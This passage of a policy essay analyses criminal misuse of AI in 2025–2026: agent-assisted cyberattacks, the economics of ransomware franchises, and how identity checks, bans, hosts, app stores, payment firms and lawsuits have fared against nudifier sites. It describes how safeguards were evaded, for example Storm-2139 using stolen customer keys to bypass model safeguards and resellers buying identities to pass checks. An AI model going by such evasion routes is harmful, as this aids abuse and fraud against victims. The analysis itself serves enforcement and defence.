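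Outside evidence sometimes reveals that accounts are connected. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) linked several accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because their users had posted about their work in a Telegram channel for those groups. Without the posts, the users might have looked like unrelated programmers.

Providers can also recognise some kinds of misuse more easily than others. An agent breaking into a hospital's network is plainly suspicious, but the support work of a franchise, such as translating messages or building a website, belongs to what OpenAI calls a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent. Providers are therefore more likely to notice AI replacing a hacker than AI helping an operator run a larger service, so their reports probably overstate the importance of self-contained crews.

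### The autumn 2026 rise in AI-assisted attacks

Government agencies learn about attacks from victims as well as from technical monitoring, so their evidence doesn't depend on which AI company supplied the model. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency blamed widely available attack software combined with cheap open-weight models or AI access bought from illegal resellers. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

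Three weeks earlier, the agency had warned of a coming surge, but *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase with the number of newly discovered software flaws. The two statements needn't conflict, because the earlier one concerned the effect of these new discoveries and the later one concerned attacks on old weaknesses. Reports from victims may also have taken several weeks to arrive.

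The FBI's warning of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes cyberattack campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces. "Super intelligence" here means ordinary AI. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that a presidential order required agencies to use the term. The FBI announced no arrests, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

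Both warnings mention ARTEX, a free program meant for testing an organisation's own defences. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and that the FBI gave no count of incidents. It cites a count of 8,427 copies of ARTEX exposed to the internet, but this is a poor measure of crime because security researchers and companies testing their own systems run some of them.

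These sources show that attacks with AI agents happened in several countries, but it is less clear how much of the rise is due to AI. Investigators sometimes have direct evidence, such as the agents' own records in Fagerland's case or traces that ARTEX leaves behind. In other cases they infer AI use from the speed of an attack, but a fast conventional program might look similar. The British agency says that current tools are noisy and easy to detect. If so, victims may notice a larger share of these attacks than of quieter ones, and more victims will recognise AI use now that agencies have published what to look for.

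Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, uses the phrase "AI agent babysitters" for hackers who now mostly supervise. The experts she quotes plausibly attribute the rise in attacks to models that have become better at coding and using other software, and that work day and night for less money than a person. But one of them bases his economic argument on the hacker Fagerland found, so his opinion isn't independent evidence. The article also reports an attack on the coding platform OpenCode, in which intruders got into the accounts of 1.4% of users and spent their money. OpenCode's founder said that an AI model had attacked the company continuously for 48 hours.

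None of this shows that the attackers worked alone. A franchise's affiliates can use the same free tools as a lone hacker.

### Smaller crews or easier franchising?

AI makes it easier for criminals to work alone and also to join or run a franchise, so it can push criminal organisations in either direction.

Consider an affiliate who collects ransoms of R a month and gives the operator a share s. Suppose it would cost him F a month to replace everything the operator provides, such as the software, the leak site and the hosting. He earns more by leaving if

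s × R > F.

If the operator keeps 20% and F is $10,000, only affiliates who collect more than $50,000 a month should leave. If AI halves F to $5,000, the threshold falls to $25,000 and more of them will set up on their own.

But AI can also cut the operator's costs, so he may be able to accept a smaller share. If he takes 10%, the threshold returns to $50,000. The Gentlemen takes 10%, and its founder claimed to have built his control panel in three days with AI's help. However, a new brand has other reasons to offer a discount.

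AI also brings in beginners. Suppose a beginner could collect $10,000 a month, but his break-ins would cost him $12,000 in tools, purchased access and time, so he stays out of the trade. If AI cuts that cost to $6,000, he can make $2,000 a month as an affiliate who gives up 20% of what he collects. Working alone, he would lose $1,000, because he would also have to pay the $5,000 for his own software and leak site. AI can therefore lead the best affiliates to leave and allow weaker ones to join.

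If this is right, franchises may not shrink, but their affiliates should become less experienced. LockBit's reliance on beginners in 2025 fits that prediction, but the police operation a year earlier is a simpler explanation.

The calculation doesn't include reputation. An affiliate who leaves a known brand has to win victims' trust again, and although AI can design a new leak site in an afternoon, it can't provide a record of keeping promises. More franchises should therefore stay together than would be expected from the costs alone.

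AI can also make a large staff easier to manage. The Russian-speaking organiser of an influence operation in the Central African Republic used Claude to write employment contracts and job descriptions, score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. Anthropic found him after a tip from a group of investigators. In other influence operations, shared instructions let people produce matching content without coordinating or even knowing one another. A criminal operator could use shared instructions in the same way to add workers who can't identify each other.

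In North Korea's remote-worker scheme, workers take technology jobs under false identities and send their wages to the government. They used to need years of training, which limited how many the country could send. According to Anthropic, some now hold such jobs although they seem unable to write basic code without Claude. Anthropic found these accounts with the help of public reports and information from other companies. AI has made each worker easier to replace, which helps a large organisation grow.

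Fraud, too, is still largely the work of groups. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes a major operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for romance scams, fake investments and police impersonation. The range of schemes suggests that the operation was a sizeable business.

### Observations that would separate the two

The number of brands can't show which mechanism is at work, because both would increase it. New brands appear when successful affiliates leave to start their own, and also when newcomers open franchises because a franchise has become cheap to run. The record number of ransomware brands in late 2026 is consistent with either mechanism, or with causes unrelated to AI.

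| What to measure | If crews are becoming self-contained | If franchising is becoming easier |
|---|---|---|
| People per operation, including outside partners | Falls | Stays the same or rises |
| Traced ransoms that the recipients split in a fixed ratio | A smaller share of all ransoms | The same share or a larger one |
| Operators' cut | May fall as operators try to keep affiliates | May fall as running costs drop |
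| Advertisements for affiliates | Fewer | More, with lower requirements |
| Sales by brokers of access to victims' networks | Fewer | More |

Ransom splits, which revealed Conti's affiliates, are a more useful test than the operator's cut alone, because the cut could fall in both cases and a lone criminal has nobody to share with. Researchers could track how often ransoms are split each year, although affiliates who hold the wallets and pay the operator later would be harder to spot.

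With access brokers, the number of sales matters more than the price, because agents could lower prices in two ways. If criminals use agents to find their own way into organisations, brokers will sell less and have to lower their prices. If brokers use agents too, access becomes cheaper to produce, so prices fall while sales rise.

A crew with a small core may still depend on outsiders. Leaked chats from The Gentlemen contain only nine active accounts, but the group also relies on outside affiliates. To establish whether a crew is self-contained, a researcher would need to count everyone who receives a share of the money.

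Police pressure, as well as AI, could make crews smaller, so researchers should look at which partners crews drop. If AI is the cause, crews would probably first stop hiring programmers, translators and people who search for security weaknesses, and keep those who handle money. If the cause is fear of informers, they would probably drop the partners who know most about them, whatever work those partners do.

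## Enforcement points for AI misuse and how each has fared

Even a criminal who works alone with AI agents depends on suppliers, any of whom could refuse him. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes misuse as a chain with three stages. Someone first obtains a model and anything else they need, such as fake accounts. The misuse then causes harm, for instance when people see a faked image. Afterwards the authorities can punish whoever did it, and companies can compensate victims or change their rules.

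Restrictions at the first stage tend to be the bluntest, because the supplier knows least about what the customer intends. A question about how to break into a network could come from a thief or from the person hired to keep thieves out. Anderljung and Hazell therefore favour restricting a model mainly where later measures are inadequate, the potential harm is large and the restriction hardly affects honest users. In simplified form, they weigh a restriction by multiplying two ratios:

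(harm from all misuse ÷ benefit from all honest use) × (share of misuse stopped ÷ share of honest use lost).

If the result is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are criminals, and an identity check stops half of the criminals and 2% of the honest customers. It turns away 500 criminals and 1,980 honest people. The check is worthwhile if the harm done by the average criminal is more than about four times the benefit to the average honest customer.

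But this assumes that every blocked criminal stops. If 400 of the 500 get back in through a reseller, the check stops only 100, and the average criminal has to do about 20 times as much harm to justify it. Judging an enforcement point therefore requires knowing how much of the misuse passes through it, what a replacement costs, how soon criminals can get one, and who else the restriction harms.

### Identity checks and limited release

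An identity check applies to everyone who opens an account for a hosted model, but not to people who run open-weight models themselves. Evading it seems to be cheap, since resellers reportedly got past Anthropic's checks by paying strangers a few dollars. Nobody seems to have published a count of misuse before and after such a check. The check also cuts off people without accepted documents and people in countries the developer doesn't serve.

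A developer can also restrict its strongest model, or that model's most dangerous capabilities, to selected customers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and approved uses. This should be harder to evade than an ordinary identity check, because a criminal has to take over a vetted customer's account instead of opening a new one, and the developer has fewer accounts to watch. The benefit lasts only until open-weight models catch up, which takes months.

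Nobody appears to have measured how much crime limited release prevents. Doing so would be hard because it requires guessing what criminals would have done with a model they never had. Limited release puts defenders outside the chosen group at a disadvantage, such as a small hospital that has to protect itself with a weaker model than a large bank can use.

### Account bans and shared signals

Bans can ruin a reseller if they come before an account has earned back its price. A provider that runs its own model can also change what the model will do for everybody, as xAI did recently with its chatbot Grok. Grok is built into the social network X, and in late 2025 users began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress the women. xAI limited image editing to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added safeguards on 14 January.

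The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted more than 428,000 posts between November and the end of March that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. There were about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, by which time Grok seemed to have stopped complying. But most were posted in the two weeks before 11 January, when media attention peaked, so requests may have started to fall before the stronger safeguards arrived. The count also doesn't measure how many people took their requests elsewhere.

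Companies can warn one another about the people they ban. In theory this makes a ban more disruptive, because the criminal loses several services at once. No one seems to have measured how well such sharing works between AI providers, but a case from advertising shows how it can fail. Indicator, a publication about online deception, examined adverts for nudifiers, services that turn a photograph of a real person into a fake nude or sexual image. Its report, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, found that at least 5,909 of the adverts, about half the sample, promoted websites or publishers Indicator had already reported to Meta. A warning achieves nothing if the recipient doesn't check new customers against it, and a mistaken one could shut an honest person out of several services.

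### Customers' keys and the Storm-2139 case

Some criminals avoid identity checks and bans by using other people's accounts. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of a network it calls Storm-2139 collected customers' logins from public sources online. They used these to log in to AI services, including Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, and bypassed the safeguards. They sold the access with instructions for making prohibited content, such as sexual images of celebrities.

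Microsoft divides the network into three groups: creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted them and supplied them to customers, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images. This resembles a supply chain of toolmakers and resellers. It may also have been a franchise, but Microsoft doesn't report whether the providers owed the creators a share of their income.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court let it seize a website important to the operation. The court papers became public in January 2025. In channels Microsoft was monitoring, members speculated about who the defendants were, and some posted personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. The lawyers also received emails from suspected members who blamed one another, including one that accused others of stealing keys and running a relay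 with more than 3,500 users. In February Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States, whose names it withheld, and was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators in several countries.

The quarrel fits Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model of shared secrets, and it resembles the suspicion that followed the seizure of RAMP. Microsoft presents the quarrel as evidence that the lawsuit disrupted and deterred the group. But Microsoft chose which messages to publish. The quarrel alone doesn't show that less stolen access reached the market, and Microsoft's account gives no figures for stolen logins, customers or abusive images before and after the seizure.

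Seizing the website also left the exposed logins available for any other group to collect. Providers can search public code for their customers' keys, cancel the ones they find and set low spending limits. These measures would hardly inconvenience honest customers, though again there seems to be no published measurement of their effect.

Providers might do more to prevent theft of AI access if they bore the losses. Anderljung and Hazell point out that an American cardholder can dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. Under a similar rule for AI, a customer who had $1 million of access stolen would owe very little, and the provider would have a strong reason to stop the spending early. Customers would then have less reason to protect their keys, so the rule might need an exception for carelessness.

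### How large is the trade in fake sexual images?

Nudifiers have faced action at almost every remaining point in the chain, which makes them the best test of what works. They are easy to use, and most offer a few free images and then charge as little as $1 per image.

In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research charity, found 181 websites that could make such images. Together they averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month. That figure probably counts someone who visits three sites as three visitors, and it includes visitors to face-swapping and photo-editing sites that some people use innocently. In 2023 the research company Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 providers in a month. The trade has probably grown since then, but the two samples are too different to show by how much.

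Even counts made a few months apart differ widely. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) found just over 10 million visits to ten leading nudifiers in October 2025. The ten largest sites in the Institute's sample had 161 million visits in the three months from December, or about 54 million a month. Traffic is unlikely to have grown fivefold that quickly, so the two lists probably contain different kinds of site.

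More usefully, Indicator found that visits to the ten sites it tracked were 4% higher than six months earlier, despite a year of lawsuits and new laws. Traffic to one well-known site had more than doubled, so some of the others must have lost visitors.

There are also fewer operators than websites. When the Institute looked closely at 28 busy sites, it found at least 12 clusters of web addresses that seemed to share an operator. An operator who loses one address may already have others running.

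### Server hosts and the closure of MrDeepfakes

Many nudifiers depend on the same few infrastructure companies, which may not know it. Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and protects them from floods of traffic, served 104 of the 181 sites, and Namecheap registered 65 of the addresses. In an earlier sample of 85 sites, Lakatos and Mantzarlis found that Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 (*AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*).

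If these companies all refused nudifiers at once, they would disrupt much of the trade. But the Institute notes that operators build their sites to be moved quickly. NauNet, the spammers' favourite registrar, was also popular but easy to replace. Cloudflare's share is therefore a reason to try refusal, but it doesn't show that the disruption would last.

The best measured case is the closure of MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sharing, rather than making, fake images. It closed on 5 May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had permanently cut it off. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes publishing such images a federal crime. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined what happened on three other forums.

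To estimate how much activity there would have been without these events, they took sections devoted to other pornography and, for each forum, found the weighted mixture that best matched the fake-image section before the events. They used this "synthetic control" as the expected level of activity for the next 23 weeks.

Posts in the fake-image section of the forum the researchers call Website A exceeded the expected level by an average of 737 a week. On Website B, posts labelled as AI-generated exceeded it by 103 a week, but the fakes and celebrities categories showed no significant change. On 4chan's board for adult requests, the excess was about 3,294 a week. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% asked for fake sexual images of someone.

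The researchers also ran the calculation on the ordinary sections, as if they had been affected. None departed from its expected level as sharply as the fake-image sections with significant increases. But 4chan had only ten sections to compare, so this result would occur there by chance one time in ten.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved rather than stopped. Activity on these forums didn't fall, but displacement probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Website A's growth began in March, before either event. An earlier study counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, an average of fewer than 200 a week over the site's life. Its former members would have had to post much more often to produce 737 extra posts a week on Website A alone. Better AI tools could explain the rest, because they make fake images easier to produce but do little for the ordinary pornography in the comparison.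 The study is strong evidence that closing one large site didn't suppress the activity, but weaker evidence that the closure made it grow elsewhere.

### Sites that share models

Some people make fake images on their own computers with an open-weight image model. They can add a small file, made from a handful of photographs, that lets the model reproduce a particular person. The Institute cites research that has found nearly 35,000 of these files for real people since late 2022, mostly on public model-sharing sites.

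Civitai is one of the largest such sites, and people have long used it to make this kind of image. According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, it turned to cryptocurrency after a mainstream payment processor withdrew, and it changed its policies in 2025 because it expected closer scrutiny. They mention the case only in passing and don't report its income or how many models it removed. Payment pressure can plausibly influence a site like this more than a criminal shop, because the site has many lawful users who would rather pay by card. Much of the disruption from losing card payments also falls on those users.

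When one site removes an image model file, copies survive elsewhere, as with language models. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, quotes a complaint by San Francisco's city attorney that earlier releases of image models "continue to circulate online" after their developers add safeguards to new ones. Removal therefore mainly affects people who don't know where else to look.

### App stores, adverts and sign-in services

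In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps on Google's app store and 47 on Apple's that could remove clothes from people in photographs. Together the apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. These totals overstate the misuse, because some of the apps have other uses, but they show how widely the stores can distribute such apps.

Apple and Google removed most of the nudifier apps from their stores. The Institute could still find many in March, but by June the same search words returned nothing. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent the companies letters about 13 more (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). The stores also removed 43 face-swapping apps after Indicator reported them. The stores can evidently clear out apps that advertise themselves as nudifiers. An app that calls itself a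 face-swapper is harder to catch, because someone has to test what it will do. Banning all face-swappers would hurt developers of ordinary photo apps.

Advertising has been harder to police. In June 2025, Meta announced in *Taking Action Against 'Nudify' Apps* (2025) that it was suing Joy Timeline HK, the maker of the CrushAI apps, in Hong Kong to stop the firm from advertising on its platforms, after repeated removals had failed. Quartz cites a count of at least 8,010 CrushAI-related adverts in the first two weeks of January 2025, or about 570 a day.

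Adverts for nudifiers continued after the lawsuit. Indicator found at least 9,156, for 11 tools, between 10 September and early December, or roughly 110 a day. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026) found at least 4,431 more from 4 December. The daily rate looks lower than in January, but these are minimum counts from different searches, so the fall may not be real. The counts also don't show whether CrushAI itself gave up. Some of the newer adverts led to services that didn't deliver the promised images, a kind of fraud also found in the market for criminal chatbots.

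Even a complete ban on adverts might have a limited effect. Of the visits to the ten largest nudifier sites, 2.7% came from display adverts and 3.6% from social media. More than half were direct, although some of those visitors may first have heard of the site through an advert. Another 25% came from search engines, and the Institute found links to nudifiers on the first page of results from Google, Bing and Yahoo. Six chatbots refused the same kind of request. Search companies could probably do more than advertising companies to reduce visits to these sites.

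Google also provided the sign-in button on 53 of the 85 sites that Lakatos and Mantzarlis studied. No one seems to have measured the effect of a company withdrawing this service. A site could replace the button with an email and password login almost immediately, with only slight inconvenience to its customers.

### Payment firms

Spammers found banks hard to replace, so payment firms look like a promising place to act against nudifiers. The Institute's software found references to the payment company Square on 39 of the 181 sites and to PayPal on 20, but a reference doesn't prove that the company was processing payments. On the 28 sites that researchers examined by hand, buttons for paying by card often led to intermediaries that convert the payment into cryptocurrency.

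At least four of the 28 sites accepted Stars, a currency that users of the messaging app Telegram can buy through Apple's or Google's store. One busy site recruited people to receive customers' money in their personal accounts, promising them $1,000–5,000 a month. Operators would have little reason to pay for arrangements like this if ordinary card processing were dependable, which suggests that payment refusal has raised their costs. Nobody has measured by how much, or how many customers give up.

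Test purchases like the spam researchers' might fill the gap, but the Institute decided against buying anything because its money would have gone to the operators. A card network could still buy credits without making an image, trace the account that received the money and press the bank to close it. The customers may be as impatient as buyers of cheap pills were, since few people will learn to use cryptocurrency for a $1 picture. But free trials and models that people run at home don't involve a payment firm.

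### Lawsuits, seizures and new laws

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudifiers in August 2024. The sites had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*. The suit later grew to cover 22.

*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports on the lawsuit's progress after 18 months. The city had formally notified eight defendants and was still trying to reach one more. Two had settled, and the city expected to win against at least three others because they hadn't responded. Eleven sites had closed, "at least in California". Some may only have blocked Californian visitors, which would not help victims elsewhere.

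Closures have also been slow. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* had reported ten closures by mid-2025, when the first defendant, Briver, settled, agreeing to a $100,000 penalty and a permanent court order. The total rose by only one over roughly the next eight months.

Criminal law has since become stronger. Under the Take It Down Act, American authorities can seize property used to publish fake sexual images of people without their consent. They first used this power against a website in June 2026, when they seized two web addresses belonging to CFake. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that French police arrested a suspected administrator and that investigators found images and videos of 14,000 people.

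*New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports that New York prosecutors seized 12 more sites in September, with images of about 1,200 people. The prosecutors believe it was the largest seizure of its kind, which can be true only of the number of sites, since CFake alone depicted many more people. In the same month, a court imposed the first prison sentence under the federal Act, of 15 years. That case also involved real images and threats of violence, so it is a poor guide to the penalty for fake images alone. No one seems to have measured yet where visitors to the seized sites went.

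The Take It Down Act is aimed at publishing intimate images without consent, including fakes, whereas British law now also covers making the fakes and supplying the tools. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime in Britain to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, makes it a crime to provide a nudification tool. But operators can register a company in one country, run it from another and choose a third country's law to govern their terms of service. One of the busiest sites was registered in both England and Belize, and its terms were governed by Estonian law. Prosecutors may therefore find it easier to prosecute users at home than operators abroad.

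### Protecting victims

Victims rarely benefit from a lawsuit against an operator, because they can't easily find out which site made an image and nobody can recall every copy. Removing an image from large platforms at least limits how many people see it. A platform can store a digital fingerprint of a reported image and block further copies. The Crime and Policing Act gives companies 48 hours to remove an image after a report, and the Take It Down Act also requires removal on request.

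Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign of removals on their three forums, but their data end in September 2025, before the American Act's May 2026 deadline for platforms to set up a removal process. Forums that exist to share such images may ignore the requirement anyway.

With other kinds of AI misuse, protection can stop the harm before it happens. Ordinary good security could have done so in nearly all the attacks that Britain's cyber agency saw in autumn 2026. Email filters are an older example, and Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam without them. Such defences work whichever model the attacker uses and however he got access to it. But potential victims have to buy and maintain them, and many small organisations don't.

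### Objections and replies

Identity checks and monitoring create a record of who people are and what they privately ask. If that record leaks, honest customers suffer most, because resellers have used somebody else's documents. Anderljung and Hazell suggest less intrusive designs. A provider can make its outputs traceable but identify the user only when police have a warrant, and look for suspicious patterns across many requests before investigating anyone. It could also ask for documents only from people who want the most dangerous capabilities.

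Researchers and security testers often ask the same questions as criminals. Anderljung and Hazell accept that restricting academics would weaken society's ability to scrutinise AI, and they propose an approval process for legitimate work. But such a process favours people at well-known institutions over independent researchers, who may be just as honest but have nobody to vouch for them.

Regional limits are blunter still, because they exclude every student and doctor in a country for what its government or some of its companies might do. The usual defence is that a foreign government's misuse can't be punished afterwards, so access is the only stage another state can control. Anderljung and Hazell explain American limits on chip exports to China this way. The argument is reasonable for chips that could support mass surveillance, but much weaker for a chatbot account, particularly when open-weight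 models of similar ability are a few months away. Developers could admit vetted universities and hospitals in excluded countries.

Private companies also do much of this policing. Microsoft needed a judge's permission to seize the Storm-2139 website, but a payment firm can drop a site like Civitai without anyone's permission and without a hearing for the site's users. Anderljung and Hazell add that detection often works best when its details stay secret, which makes a mistaken decision even harder to challenge. However, companies see abuse first and can act before a prosecutor has found the defendant. They could meet part of the objection by giving clear reasons for their decisions, offering a working appeal and publishing error rates, without revealing how detection works.

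Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reports warnings from legal experts that suits against nudifiers may lead to broader free-speech challenges. These objections carry less weight against restrictions on a service built to digitally undress strangers, which has almost no legitimate use, than against restrictions on a general-purpose model.

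### The points compared

| Enforcement point | Evidence about AI misuse | Inference from older crimes | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Resellers reportedly bought identities for a few dollars | Dearer accounts hurt bulk sellers most | People without documents or in excluded countries |
| Limited release | No measured result | No close parallel | Researchers and small defenders left out |
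| Bans and model safeguards | Requests to Grok fell, but so did publicity | Bans work if accounts cost more than they earn | Customers banned by mistake |
| Shared signals | About half of one sample of Meta adverts came from sources already reported | Banks acted on nearly all complaints about spammers | People reported by mistake |
| Customers' keys | Storm-2139's members quarrelled; no measured fall in theft | Liability gives card companies a reason to prevent fraud | Few people |
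| Server hosts | MrDeepfakes closed; activity on other forums rose | Most sites replace a host within days | Lawful sites cut off by mistake |
| Model-sharing sites | Civitai lost a payment processor and changed its policies; effect unmeasured | Copies outlast removal, as with leaked malware | Artists and researchers |
| App stores | Openly labelled nudifiers disappeared from searches; disguised ones remained | No close parallel | Makers of photo apps |
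| Adverts and sign-in | Adverts continued after Meta's lawsuit; no test of sign-in | Sellers find other ways to reach customers | Few people |
| Payment firms | Nudifiers use costly detours; effect on sales unmeasured | Persistent complaints nearly ended card sales of some counterfeit software | Lawful users of mixed sites |
| Legal action | Eleven sites closed, at least in California, in 18 months | Brands can suffer lasting damage while the trade continues | Lawful speakers, if courts go too far |
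| Protection of victims | Ordinary security would have stopped nearly all AI-assisted attacks seen by one agency | Email filters block most spam | Potential victims, who pay for it |
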